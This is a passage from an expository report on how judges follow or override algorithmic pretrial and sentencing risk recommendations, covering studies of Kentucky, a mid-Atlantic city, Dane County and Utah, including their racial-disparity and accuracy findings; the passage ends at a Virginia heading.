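Here *O*ᵢⱼ is 1 if judge *j* overrides the recommendation for defendant *i*, and *B*ᵢ is 1 if the defendant is Black. *α*ⱼ measures how often judge *j* overrides in general, *β* is the average racial gap in overrides among defendants before the same judge, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the part of the decision that the model does not explain. In the table, *β* is zero.

If Judge 2 instead overrides 65 per cent of recommendations for white defendants and 75 per cent for Black defendants, while Judge 1 stays the same, the statewide gap grows to 20 points and *β* is about 7. The other 13 or so points come from which judge defendants appear before. The regression gives Judge 2 more weight because that judge sees both groups in equal numbers. A judge who saw only white defendants would not affect the estimate of *β*.

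A racial gap that comes from differences between judges can still be unfair. A Black defendant loses the same freedom whether the judge is strict with everyone or biased. The judge may even have become strict because many local defendants are Black, and comparing defendants who had the same judge would hide this. That comparison is the better test of whether a judge treats similar people alike, while the statewide gap better describes the policy's effect on each group.

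### The gap at moderate risk

Albright found both kinds of gap in an earlier study, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), which used Kentucky's records of initial bail decisions. Judges in whiter counties responded more to the new default, which widened the statewide racial gap. Among defendants with moderate scores, individual judges were also more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

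Albright's result and Stevenson's could both be correct. Stevenson measured whether the reform changed disparities in detention across all defendants, while Albright measured the first bail decision at a particular risk level. Judges could require money bail more often from Black defendants with moderate scores without much effect on detention if many of those defendants could pay.

"Moderate" also leaves more room for interpretation than "low". Criminal Legal News quotes one explanation, that judges treated the label as low risk for white defendants and high risk for Black defendants. The records cannot confirm this because they contain the judges' decisions but not their reasoning.

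The moderate band covers total scores from 6 to 13, but grouping these scores is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Judges did not know the total scores, and Albright's 2025 paper shows that they granted release without money bail at similar rates across the band.

The two groups also do not appear to have had very different risk levels overall. A Washington Courts document describes a 2010 validation of Kentucky's tool in which Black and white defendants had nearly identical final risk levels. That validation predates the March 2011 changes to the tool's points, so it is only indirect evidence about the cases under the reform.

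### Charges and police reports

A judge may override a recommendation for good reasons that the score doesn't capture. Someone arrested for shoplifting and someone arrested for threatening a former partner could both have moderate scores, but the judge would hear about the threat. If Black defendants' cases more often involved such facts, an analysis that left them out would have omitted-variable bias.

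Albright compared defendants who were similar in the facts the state recorded. In the 2025 study, she controlled for the level and class of the most serious charge, the judge, the county and the items in the score. An analyst testing for a racial gap can use the same controls. They account for the difference between a misdemeanour and a serious felony, but the data don't include the police report, so they can't account for everything the officer reads out from it.

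A fairly small hidden difference between cases could explain a small racial gap in overrides. Suppose a judge overrides 50 per cent of recommendations for white defendants and 55 per cent for Black defendants with the same score and charge. Suppose also that an alarming police report raises the chance of an override from 40 to 80 per cent for both groups. Such reports would explain the whole gap if they occurred in 25 per cent of white defendants' cases and 37.5 per cent of Black defendants' cases.

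Controlling for the charge can also cause included-variable bias if police charge Black people more severely for the same conduct. Police in Kentucky can file charges without a prosecutor's review, so a judge may hear a charge that a prosecutor would later reduce.

The timing of the reform offers another check, because judges heard about charges and police reports both before and after June 2011. If those facts and their influence on judges stayed the same, they could explain a constant racial gap but not one that grew when the recommendation was introduced. This argument is weaker if judges who need a reason to depart from the new default start paying more attention to the police report, as they may.

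Blind ratings of a random sample of calls, like those suggested above for the Canadian case files, could address much of the remaining doubt, because an analyst could then compare overrides among cases where the incident sounded equally serious.

### How a recommendation affects judges

Kentucky's judges already had access to risk levels before the reform, so Albright could study what happened when the state added a recommendation. Her main dataset has about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Under the reform, police were also to issue citations instead of making arrests for some offences. She excluded those offences because a change in who went to jail might otherwise have looked like a change in judges' decisions.

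In her model, a judge weighs possible blame for detaining someone against possible blame for releasing them. The judge sets money bail when

*p*ₔ × *c*ₔ < *p*ₘ × *c*ₘ

where *p*ₔ is the chance that money bail keeps the person in jail and *c*ₔ is the cost to the judge if it does. The chance of misconduct after release without money bail is *p*ₘ, and *c*ₘ is the cost to the judge if that happens.

Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level, so a recommendation that only provided this information would not change their decisions. But it might also lower *c*ₘ, because a judge who releases someone on the state's recommendation can partly blame the legislature if that person commits a crime. If *c*ₘ does fall, judges should release more people with low and moderate scores without money bail, and decisions for people with high scores should not change.

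Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases, an increase equal to roughly half of its earlier level. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

But the reform also required judges to hear the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase could have come from new information. To separate the recommendation's effect from that of the information, Albright compared people on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk. After the reform, release without money bail was an estimated 12.7 percentage points more common at a score of 13 than at 14. Before the reform, the gap was 6.5 points, which reflects the different labels and the higher rate of felony convictions among people just above the boundary. The difference, 6.2 points, is her first estimate of the recommendation's effect.

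She then used the boundary between low and moderate risk to estimate how often judges had used the level before the reform. The recommendation is the same on both sides of that boundary, so only the label changes. The jump there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). The effect of the recommendation is then

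*R* = 6.2 − 0.20 × *L*

where *L* is the effect in percentage points of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". From the jump before the reform, Albright calculated that *L* was between 0 and 8.1, so *R* is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 per cent of people who scored 14 got release without money bail, so this is an increase of about 30 to 40 per cent for cases near the boundary.

The 80 per cent figure is less certain than the narrow range suggests, because it assumes that judges used risk levels equally often at both boundaries and Albright had less than three months of data from before the reform. She also examined people with misdemeanour charges and a score of zero, whom judges could easily recognise as low risk without being told. Their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 per cent, which is strong evidence that something other than new information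 affected judges.

Reduced blame is a plausible explanation, but some judges may also have simply obeyed the statute, under which a judge "shall" release low-risk defendants. A recommendation from a software company or a court office might have less influence than a statute.

Either mechanism could produce a racial gap in overrides even if judges considered two defendants equally dangerous. For example, judges might expect more public anger over a crime by a Black defendant they had released, so the recommendation would protect them less in such cases. Albright's 2025 paper does not test whether the effect differed by race.

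### The current tool and automatic release

In July 2013, Kentucky replaced its own tool with the Public Safety Assessment, the last change in Albright's 2025 history of the state's tools. *Public safety assessment*, a study of 164,597 Kentucky cases, found that the new tool's accuracy was in line with generally accepted standards in the field. Results from 2011 to 2013 may not apply to the new tool, because a "moderate" score on it can describe a different group of people than the same score on the old one.

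Kentucky has also removed some decisions from judges. Under a programme that the law firm Adams Attorneys described in 2017, people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours are released automatically, with some exceptions, if their combined score is from 2 to 7 on a scale that runs to 12. Albright found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (2025) that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43 per cent and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. Its estimated effect on rearrest, 0.7 percentage points, was not statistically significant.

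Once an analyst excludes these automatic releases, the remaining people with moderate scores will more often face felony or violent charges, so controlling for the charge matters more than it did in 2011.

*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, recommends more research, training for judges and perhaps a complete overhaul of the algorithm. A bill drafted for the 2025 session of the Kentucky General Assembly proposed regular checks of whether the tool predicts accurately for every racial group. These checks could find errors in the scores but would not detect a judge who requires money bail more often from Black defendants than from white defendants with the same score.

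## Bail judges measured against later outcomes

A judge who overrides a recommendation is often making a prediction. If she detains someone recommended for release, she presumably expects him to miss court or commit a crime. An outcome test compares such predictions with what people later did. It can show that a judge chooses whom to detain no better than chance, which an equal-score comparison would miss if she treated every group alike.

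The economist Gary Becker introduced the outcome test in 1957. According to Gaebler and Goel, he meant it to reduce omitted-variable bias. The results of decisions can reveal the standard a judge applied, even if the analyst lacks some of the facts she saw. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) give the example of a bank whose minority borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers. The bank may have lent only to exceptionally well-qualified minority applicants. Similarly, if released Black defendants commit less misconduct than released white defendants, judges may have held Black defendants to a stricter standard for release.

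### Groups with different spreads of risk

The outcome test compares averages, which can differ between groups even when a judge applies one standard to everyone. Suppose the score recommends detention for 100 people in each of two groups. The judge knows each person's true risk of misconduct and releases anyone whose risk is 30 per cent or less.

| True risk | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
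| 10% | 20 people | 60 people | Release |
| 30% | 60 people | 20 people | Release |
| 50% | 20 people | 20 people | Detain |

The judge releases 80 people in each group. On average, 20 of those in group A commit misconduct (25 per cent), compared with 12 in group B (15 per cent). She used the same cut-off for both groups, but an outcome test would suggest that she held group B to a stricter standard.

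The test can even get the direction of a bias wrong. If the judge released everyone in group B, including the 20 people with a 50 per cent risk, 22 of the 100 would commit misconduct. That is below group A's 25 per cent, so the test would still suggest that she was harsher on group B when she had been more lenient.

This problem is called infra-marginality. A fair comparison would look only at the riskiest people the judge was willing to release in each group, but the records do not identify them. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that error rates have the same problem, because differences between groups reflect how risk is distributed within each group more than the quality of the decisions.

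Simoiu and colleagues developed an alternative, the threshold test, which jointly estimates the distribution of risk in each group and the cut-off applied to it. They used it on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality could make the ordinary outcome test misleading in practice.

### Outcomes that nobody can see

Bail decisions also have the selective labels problem, because a defendant held in jail cannot miss court or commit a crime in the community. Analysts can therefore see how downward overrides turned out, but not upward ones, in which a judge jails someone the algorithm recommended releasing.

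Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that an analysis ignores facts outside the data if it assumes detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. If a judge detained one man because of a threat in the police report and released another who had made no threat, the released man's conduct is a poor guide to what the detained man would have done.

### A bail court with 62 judges

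In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated these unseen outcomes for a large, unnamed city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The latest version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025), has the same main findings. The detailed figures below are from the 2023 working paper.

The data cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The researchers excluded people whom another authority had asked the jail to hold, because the judge could not have released them. The law in the city directs judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before the case ends. Later misconduct is therefore a much fairer measure of their decisions than of prison overrides, which can rest on medical needs.

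The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest, about 16 per cent of cases, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins. Judges generally decide from a written report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes. The report also contains facts the tool does not use, such as race, address and a description of the charges. A pretrial officer can add aggravating factors, most often a perceived threat to the community, and, with a supervisor's approval, recommend an override.

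Twelve per cent of the people the tool recommended for release stayed in jail, and 54 per cent of those it recommended for detention were released. The overall override rate was 18 per cent.

These rates depend on whether the person actually left jail, so a defendant given money bail counts as released if he pays and as detained if he does not. Some upward overrides may therefore reflect a judge's mistaken guess about what someone could afford. In the Kentucky studies, by contrast, requiring money from a low- or moderate-risk defendant was itself an override.

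### Judge and tool at the same release rate

Judges can override because they want to release more or fewer people than the tool recommends, or because they disagree about who is dangerous. To isolate the disagreement, Angelova and colleagues calculate for each judge *j*

Δⱼ = *M*ⱼ − *A*ⱼ

where *M*ⱼ is the misconduct rate among people the judge released. *A*ⱼ is the rate that would have resulted from releasing the same share of defendants in order of their scores, lowest first. A positive Δⱼ means that the judge chose less accurately than the tool.

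Suppose a judge sees 1,000 people and releases 800. The tool would have released 700 of the same people, 90 of whom commit misconduct. The other 100 people the judge releases have high scores, and 30 of them commit misconduct. The tool would instead have released 100 people with lower scores, 11 of whom would have committed misconduct. The misconduct rate is therefore 15 per cent for the judge (120 of 800) and 12.6 per cent for the tool (101 of 800), and the difference comes entirely from the people on whom they disagree.

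If a judge ranked defendants exactly as the tool does but used a different cutoff for release, her Δⱼ would be zero no matter how many recommendations she overrode. Δⱼ therefore measures how well judges choose between defendants, not the share of individual overrides that were mistakes.

### How the court's rota helps

To find *A*ⱼ, the researchers need the misconduct rate for everyone below a given score, including people whom judges detained. The court runs day and night with judges on a rota, so people arrested at the same time and place get a judge close to randomly. Each judge should therefore see people of about the same average risk. The researchers confirmed that people's recorded characteristics were balanced between judges within the same shifts and periods.

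If one judge released everybody, her cases would show the misconduct rate for all defendants, and that rate would apply to the other judges' cases too. The cases of a judge who releases nearly everybody give a range for that rate. Suppose she releases 95 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of those 95 commit misconduct. If she released all 100, the rate would be between 13 per cent, if none of the other five committed misconduct, and 18 per cent, if all five did. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, combine ranges like this from many judges to evaluate bail policies.

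To estimate the misconduct rate if judges had released everyone, Angelova and colleagues plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of people the judge released. They fit a straight line through the 62 points and read its value at a release rate of 100 per cent, which is 14.7 per cent. The same method gives 13.8 per cent for people whom the tool recommended for release.

The line is necessary because the records alone barely narrow down how many judges did worse than the tool. When the researchers ignored the assignment of judges and assumed either that no detained person would have committed misconduct or that all of them would, the share could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent. When they followed the line as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the extremes only beyond that point, at least 87 per cent of judges did worse than the tool.

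### Most judges did worse than the tool

In the main estimate, 90 per cent of judges had more misconduct among the people they released than the tool would have had at the same release rate, while the other 10 per cent did better than the tool. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

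Luck does not explain all the variation between judges. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after allowing for statistical noise.

The paper's averages also allow a rough calculation of how each kind of override turned out. The rates for detained people below come from subtracting the misconduct of released people from the misconduct expected if everyone had been released.

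| Recommendation | Result | People per 1,000 | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 739 | 14% |
| Release | Detained | 101 | 10% (estimated) |
| Detain | Released | 86 | 29% |
| Detain | Detained | 74 | 8% (estimated) |

People released against a detention recommendation committed misconduct about twice as often as people released as the tool recommended, so the tool had correctly rated them as riskier. If the estimate is right, people detained against a release recommendation would have committed misconduct no more often than people who were released with the same recommendation. Judges would have had better results if they had followed the tool for both groups.

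The last row is hard to believe. It implies that, among people recommended for detention, judges freed those with a 29 per cent risk and held those with an 8 per cent risk. Some of this may be real, because misconduct was about as common among people released by stricter judges as among those released by lenient ones, which is odd if the stricter judges were detaining the most dangerous people. But the 14.7 per cent figure has a standard error of one percentage point, and so few people fall into the last row that an error of that size would change the row's estimate by more than 13 points.

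The comparison with random release depends directly on the same figure, so it is imprecise too. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of judges who did worse than chance is about 42 to 97 per cent. The comparison with the tool is more precise, with an interval of about 78 to 100 per cent.

Angelova and colleagues also note that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released people from 15.9 to 14.7 per cent. The number of people committing misconduct would still have risen, from about 131 to 147 per 1,000 defendants, because more people would have been released.

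### What the better judges did differently

The researchers put judges with at least a 90 per cent estimated chance of doing worse than the tool in a "low-skill" group and all others in a "high-skill" group. The high-skill group can therefore include judges who probably did worse than the tool. Its overall misconduct rate was still 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the low-skill group's rate was 3.5 points above the tool's.

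The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and used the tool's own inputs in similar ways. For example, both were about 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone else with the same score. They differed more in how they used the other facts in the report:

- Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill judges to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct.
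- They were much more likely to release people charged with a violent crime against an adult, and people with aggravating factors, although both facts did predict misconduct.

The address finding is relevant to whether judges follow the rules, as well as to accuracy, because the city tells them they cannot base a decision only on where a defendant lives. It does not prove that anyone broke that rule, since a judge could give an address too much weight while also considering other facts.

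These habits explain little of the difference in performance. The researchers trained a model to predict low-skill judges' decisions and estimated how much misconduct the predicted decisions would have caused. The judges' predictable use of the tool's inputs explained 0.7 of the 3.5 extra percentage points. Adding the address, the charges and the other facts coded from the reports raised this to 1.0. The remaining 2.5 points came from decisions that the recorded facts did not predict, which the researchers attribute to noise and inconsistency.

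High-skill judges, by contrast, did better than a model of their own decisions, so they seem to have noticed something useful that the model missed. What they noticed is unclear, since judges in this court rarely learn much beyond the report. They may have read the descriptions of the charges more carefully or combined the facts in ways the model did not.

One source of noise was a judge's recent experience. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants over the next four shifts fell by 5.6 percentage points among low-skill judges and hardly changed among high-skill judges. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. No override policy would list another person's crime as a reason to detain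 someone. Comparing defendants with equal scores could reveal the resulting racial disparity, but an analyst would need the order of each judge's cases to find the cause.

The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to set money bail. High-skill judges were less likely to weigh demographic facts, mainly race, and more likely to weigh mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. With so few judges, both differences are at the edge of statistical significance.

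### Accuracy and racial fairness

A judge might accept more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally. To check this, Angelova and colleagues estimated the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This avoids the problem in the example of groups A and B because it adjusts for differences in risk between the groups instead of comparing their average outcomes.

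About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap than the tool. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to have a smaller gap, though they did not eliminate it. A trade-off between accuracy and fairness therefore does not explain why the other judges did badly.

### Objections and limits

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the evidence on what distinguishes the better judges suggestive, because 62 judges is a small sample. They tested eight characteristics, including experience and political affiliation, and found only one significant difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the high-skill group. This result may be a false alarm, since eight independent tests would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one.

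Judges also do more than detain or release, which complicates the comparison. Methods that use the assignment of judges usually assume that a judge affects the outcome only through the decision under study. Kolesár and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if judges also make other decisions that affect the outcome, such as setting the terms of probation. In the mid-Atlantic city, high-skill judges were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If those conditions prevent misconduct, some of these judges may be better at helping defendants than at predicting what they will do. Angelova and colleagues cite evidence that money bail does not affect misconduct, but that evidence does not cover treatment or supervision.

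The choice of outcome matters too. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, a 2026 paper, calls both this choice and the choice of how to measure accuracy normative. Most of the misconduct in this study consisted of new arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society.

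Judges may also have aims besides preventing misconduct, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. The law in this city rules out other aims, but a judge might still release a father because his children need him, or detain someone to avoid blame, a motive in Albright's model of Kentucky judges. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the tool within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and found that at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the tool in each group. Favouring one of these groups is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the comparison would not detect a judge who was merciful for reasons equally common in all of them.

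Another study, by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, relied less on assumptions about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that he used data on a different set of bail judges and estimated that at least 20 per cent made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This does not contradict the 90 per cent estimate, because the 20 per cent is a minimum and Rambachan was not measuring how judges perform when they override a tool.

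### Accurate overrides and permitted ones

An override can follow the stated criteria and still predict badly. If gang members in a prison break the rules no more often than other prisoners with the same score, an officer who moves every gang member to a higher custody level, as the policy allows, will fail an outcome test because the criterion is bad.

Conversely, an officer might break the rules and still pass the test by predicting violence well from something the policy does not mention, such as a prisoner's home neighbourhood.

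The method used in the bail study will also be hard to apply to many other overrides. It needs many decision-makers, cases assigned to them almost at random, and one aim that researchers can measure. Angelova and colleagues note that it is difficult to apply to sentencing because judges may pursue several aims at once. Since every judge in their data saw the tool's recommendation, the study cannot show whether seeing it made their decisions better or worse. Testing that would require randomising who sees it.

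## A randomised trial of bail recommendations in Wisconsin

Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, researchers arranged for judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, to see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about half of bail cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) and believe it was the first real-world randomised trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions.

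### What the judge saw

The PSA scores a defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and has a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Its nine inputs cover age and criminal history but not race or sex. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its weights appear to come from a logistic regression, with the odds ratios rounded to whole numbers. The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning them into a recommendation.

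In Dane County, the mildest recommendation is a signature bond, the local name for release on a promise to return. The others all involve cash bail. The researchers treat the recommendation as a choice between a signature bond and cash bail.

A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and prosecutors could not influence the numbers. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history they were based on. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the person's job, family or time in the area.

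The published analyses cover the first cases of 1,891 people, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial, and the researchers call the results preliminary. They recorded whether each person missed court, committed a new crime or committed a new violent crime.

### What random assignment adds

Let *A* be the recommendation, *D*(0) the judge's decision without seeing it and *D*(1) the decision after seeing it. An ordinary record of overrides contains only *A* and *D*(1). If they match, the judge may have followed the recommendation or reached the same decision independently.

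Random assignment should make the people in the two groups alike on average, even in facts that only the judge heard. Any difference in decisions beyond chance is therefore an effect of the printout. Staff also scored the cases in which the judge saw no printout, so the researchers know what the recommendation would have been.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the rest of the printout. A judge might ignore the recommendation but respond to the list of past convictions. In Kentucky, Albright could partly separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk level.

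### Small changes in opposite directions

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compare the judges' decisions with the recommendations in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a version of which appeared in a journal in 2025. Their counts give these rates of cash bail:

| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
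| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The printout raised the overall rate of cash bail by 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3.5 to 4.3. This average combines an 8.3-point increase in cases where the PSA recommended cash bail (interval 0.8 to 15.8) with a 3.4-point decrease in cases where it did not (−7.2 to 0.4).

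Agreement with the PSA rose from 70 to 76 per cent, an estimated increase of 6 points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10. The printout therefore probably influenced some decisions, though not many. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review similarly found that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Agreement is not reliance

When judges did not see the PSA's recommendations, their decisions still matched 70 per cent of them. About 57 per cent would have matched by chance, because judges usually chose a signature bond and the PSA usually recommended one. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence that judges rely on a tool.

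The table below compares the decisions judges would make with and without seeing the recommendation, for 1,000 people recommended for cash bail. The totals come from the trial, but the four inner numbers are based on the assumption that seeing the recommendation never led a judge who would have set cash bail to decide against it.

| | Cash bail after seeing it | Signature bond after seeing it | Total |
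|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail without it | 433 | 0 | 433 |
| Signature bond without it | 83 | 484 | 567 |
| Total | 516 | 484 | 1,000 |

After seeing the recommendation, judges agreed with it in 516 cases, but it changed their decision in only 83 of them. In the other 433, they would have required cash bail anyway.

The same totals could also arise if the printout changed more of the judge's decisions. It might have moved 183 people from a signature bond to cash bail and another 100 from cash bail to a signature bond, perhaps because a short criminal record reassured the judge. The trial measures the net change of 83 but cannot show how many decisions changed, since no judge decided the same case both with and without the printout.

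Disagreement is just as ambiguous. Judges who were given the printout departed from the recommendation in 232 of 948 cases (24 per cent), and an auditor would normally count all of these as overrides. But judges who were not given it also decided differently from the recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30 per cent), although they had seen no recommendation to override. Many of the 232 decisions may likewise reflect the judge's own view of the case rather than a considered rejection of the PSA, and the judge may not have read the printout.

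In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues asked eight judges who regularly use the PSA to think aloud as they decided made-up cases. The judges then learned how the recommendation would have changed if one fact about the defendant had been different. At first, they mistook these hypothetical changes for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored them because their job was to decide about the actual defendant, and their decisions stayed the same. Someone reading only a court record of those decisions could not tell whether the judges had dismissed the extra information or never read it.

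### Accuracy

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who goes on to miss court or commit a crime. They cannot observe the first kind of error because of selective labels. Random assignment of the printout still lets them measure how much it changed the total error rate, though not the rate itself.

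Each group should have the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If judges with the printout give signature bonds to more of these people, they must be requiring cash bail from fewer of them. So

change in error rate = Δ Pr(signature bond, misconduct) − Δ Pr(signature bond, no misconduct)

where Δ means the rate with the printout minus the rate without it. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, the share of people who got a signature bond and committed a new crime fell by 1.07 points. The share who got one and did not commit a crime rose by 0.67 points. The error rate therefore fell by an estimated 1.74 points. The same calculation for each outcome gives:

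| Outcome | Change in error rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.8 | −6.6 to 8.1 |
| New crime | −1.7 | −9.0 to 5.5 |
| New violent crime | +2.0 | −3.0 to 7.0 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated outcome data and adjusted for recorded facts about each person, which can make the estimates more precise. They also found no significant change in accuracy. Among cases with a cash-bail recommendation, they found no clear improvement in how often judges correctly overrode it. The raw intervals are wide, so the printout could still have raised or lowered accuracy by several points.

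### How the PSA would have done alone

The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while judges required it in about 25 per cent. No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results that fit the data. They found that following every recommendation would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. For violent crime, the PSA also had a significantly higher total error rate than judges who decided without seeing it.

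The preferred system depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, judges did better than the PSA if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, judges did better if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. At lower ratios, the data did not clearly favour either.

The Dane County analysis used the PSA's own, stricter cut-off, while Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a tool at the same release rate. This may be why these results seem to conflict with their finding that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. If 6 people in 100 would commit a violent crime on a signature bond, a rule that requires cash bail from 36 of the 100 will do so unnecessarily for at least 30, while a judge who requires it from 25 could do so unnecessarily for as few as 19. The problem with the PSA may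 therefore have been its cut-off rather than how it ranked people by danger.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open-source language model, on the PSA's inputs. It too would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges. They then looked for the best way to use the PSA and found that judges should see it only for people with fairly high scores and the violence flag. Even this approach would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

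### Results by sex and race

Imai and colleagues' counts also show how often judges required cash bail from each group:

| Group | Without printout | With printout | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41 of 196 (21%) | 33 of 204 (16%) | −4.7 (−12.4 to 2.9) |
| Non-white men | 105 of 366 (29%) | 110 of 368 (30%) | +1.2 (−5.4 to 7.8) |
| White men | 92 of 381 (24%) | 100 of 376 (27%) | +2.4 (−3.7 to 8.6) |

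Using a more elaborate model, the researchers found suggestive evidence that the printout made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards riskier men. The printout appeared to widen the existing gap between the sexes. The model assumes that the recorded facts include everything relevant that the judge knew, although the judge also had the police account and heard from the lawyers. The researchers varied this assumption and got broadly similar results, but with much more uncertainty for women.

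It is unclear from the raw counts whether the effect differed by sex. The effect was 6.6 points lower for women than for men, with an interval from −15.5 to 2.3. Almost all of the fall in cash bail for women was among non-white women, whose rate dropped from 17 of 81 to 6 of 73. That is a large change, but only 23 women in the two groups combined were given cash bail.

The researchers found no significant effect on racial fairness among men, but the trial had too little statistical power to support a firm conclusion. Judges required cash bail from non-white men more often than from white men, by 4.5 percentage points without the printout and 3.3 points with it. The interval for the change in this gap runs from a 10-point reduction to an 8-point increase. The gaps were also calculated without holding the scores fixed, so they do not show whether judges treated white and non-white men with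 equal scores differently.

### One county's judges

The same judges decided cases with and without the printout, so what they learned from one case could have affected the next. Imai and colleagues checked whether decisions depended on how many people had a printout on the previous hearing date. They found no sign of this (p = 0.71), but their test could reliably detect only an effect large enough to make the odds of a harsher decision about 2.7 times as high. The test would also miss slow learning. If judges gradually picked up the PSA's logic and applied it to every case, the trial would understate the tool's influence.

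*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the design of such an experiment can change the measured effect on judges. The published analyses pool all the decisions, so they don't show whether one judge followed the PSA closely while another ignored it. With few judges in one county, either habit could greatly affect the average.

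The results can depend heavily on the place. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from a sister trial in four Utah counties, where judges were generally harsher than the PSA, the reverse of Dane County. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, Utah judges granted it in only about 20 per cent of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 28 per cent if they had.

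### Would cash bail have helped?

The PSA predicts what a person will do if released without cash bail, but not whether cash bail would change that. Suppose cash bail would cut one man's chance of rearrest from 40 per cent to 10, but leave another man's at 40. Both men could have the same PSA score, because each has a 40 per cent chance of rearrest if released without it, though the case for requiring cash bail is much stronger for the first.

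*Triage Score* proposes a way to take this into account. It divides people into four types: those who would be rearrested only if not given cash bail, only if given it, in both cases, or in neither. A court then decides how good or bad each decision would be for each type. The paper applies the method to the Utah data and reports that the conclusions differ substantially from those based on risk alone, but it does not build a score for courts to use.

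Nobody can observe a person's type, because each person gets only one decision. The researchers therefore assume they know everything that influenced the judge. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in Dane County, because Utah judges decided from written files without a hearing and the researchers obtained those files.

The method could change which overrides count as mistakes. If a judge released the second man against a recommendation and the police rearrested him, Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure would count the decision as wrong. If the police would have rearrested him either way, cash bail would have taken his money or his freedom without preventing the arrest.

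## Sentencing in Virginia

In Virginia, people convicted of certain drug and property crimes get a risk score before sentencing, and a low score leads to a recommendation to keep them out of jail or prison. Judges may ignore the recommendation. Among defendants with the same score, judges have been more lenient towards those under 23 than towards older ones, and harsher towards Black defendants than white ones. This comparison shows both differences but not whether either is justified.

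### The nonviolent risk assessment

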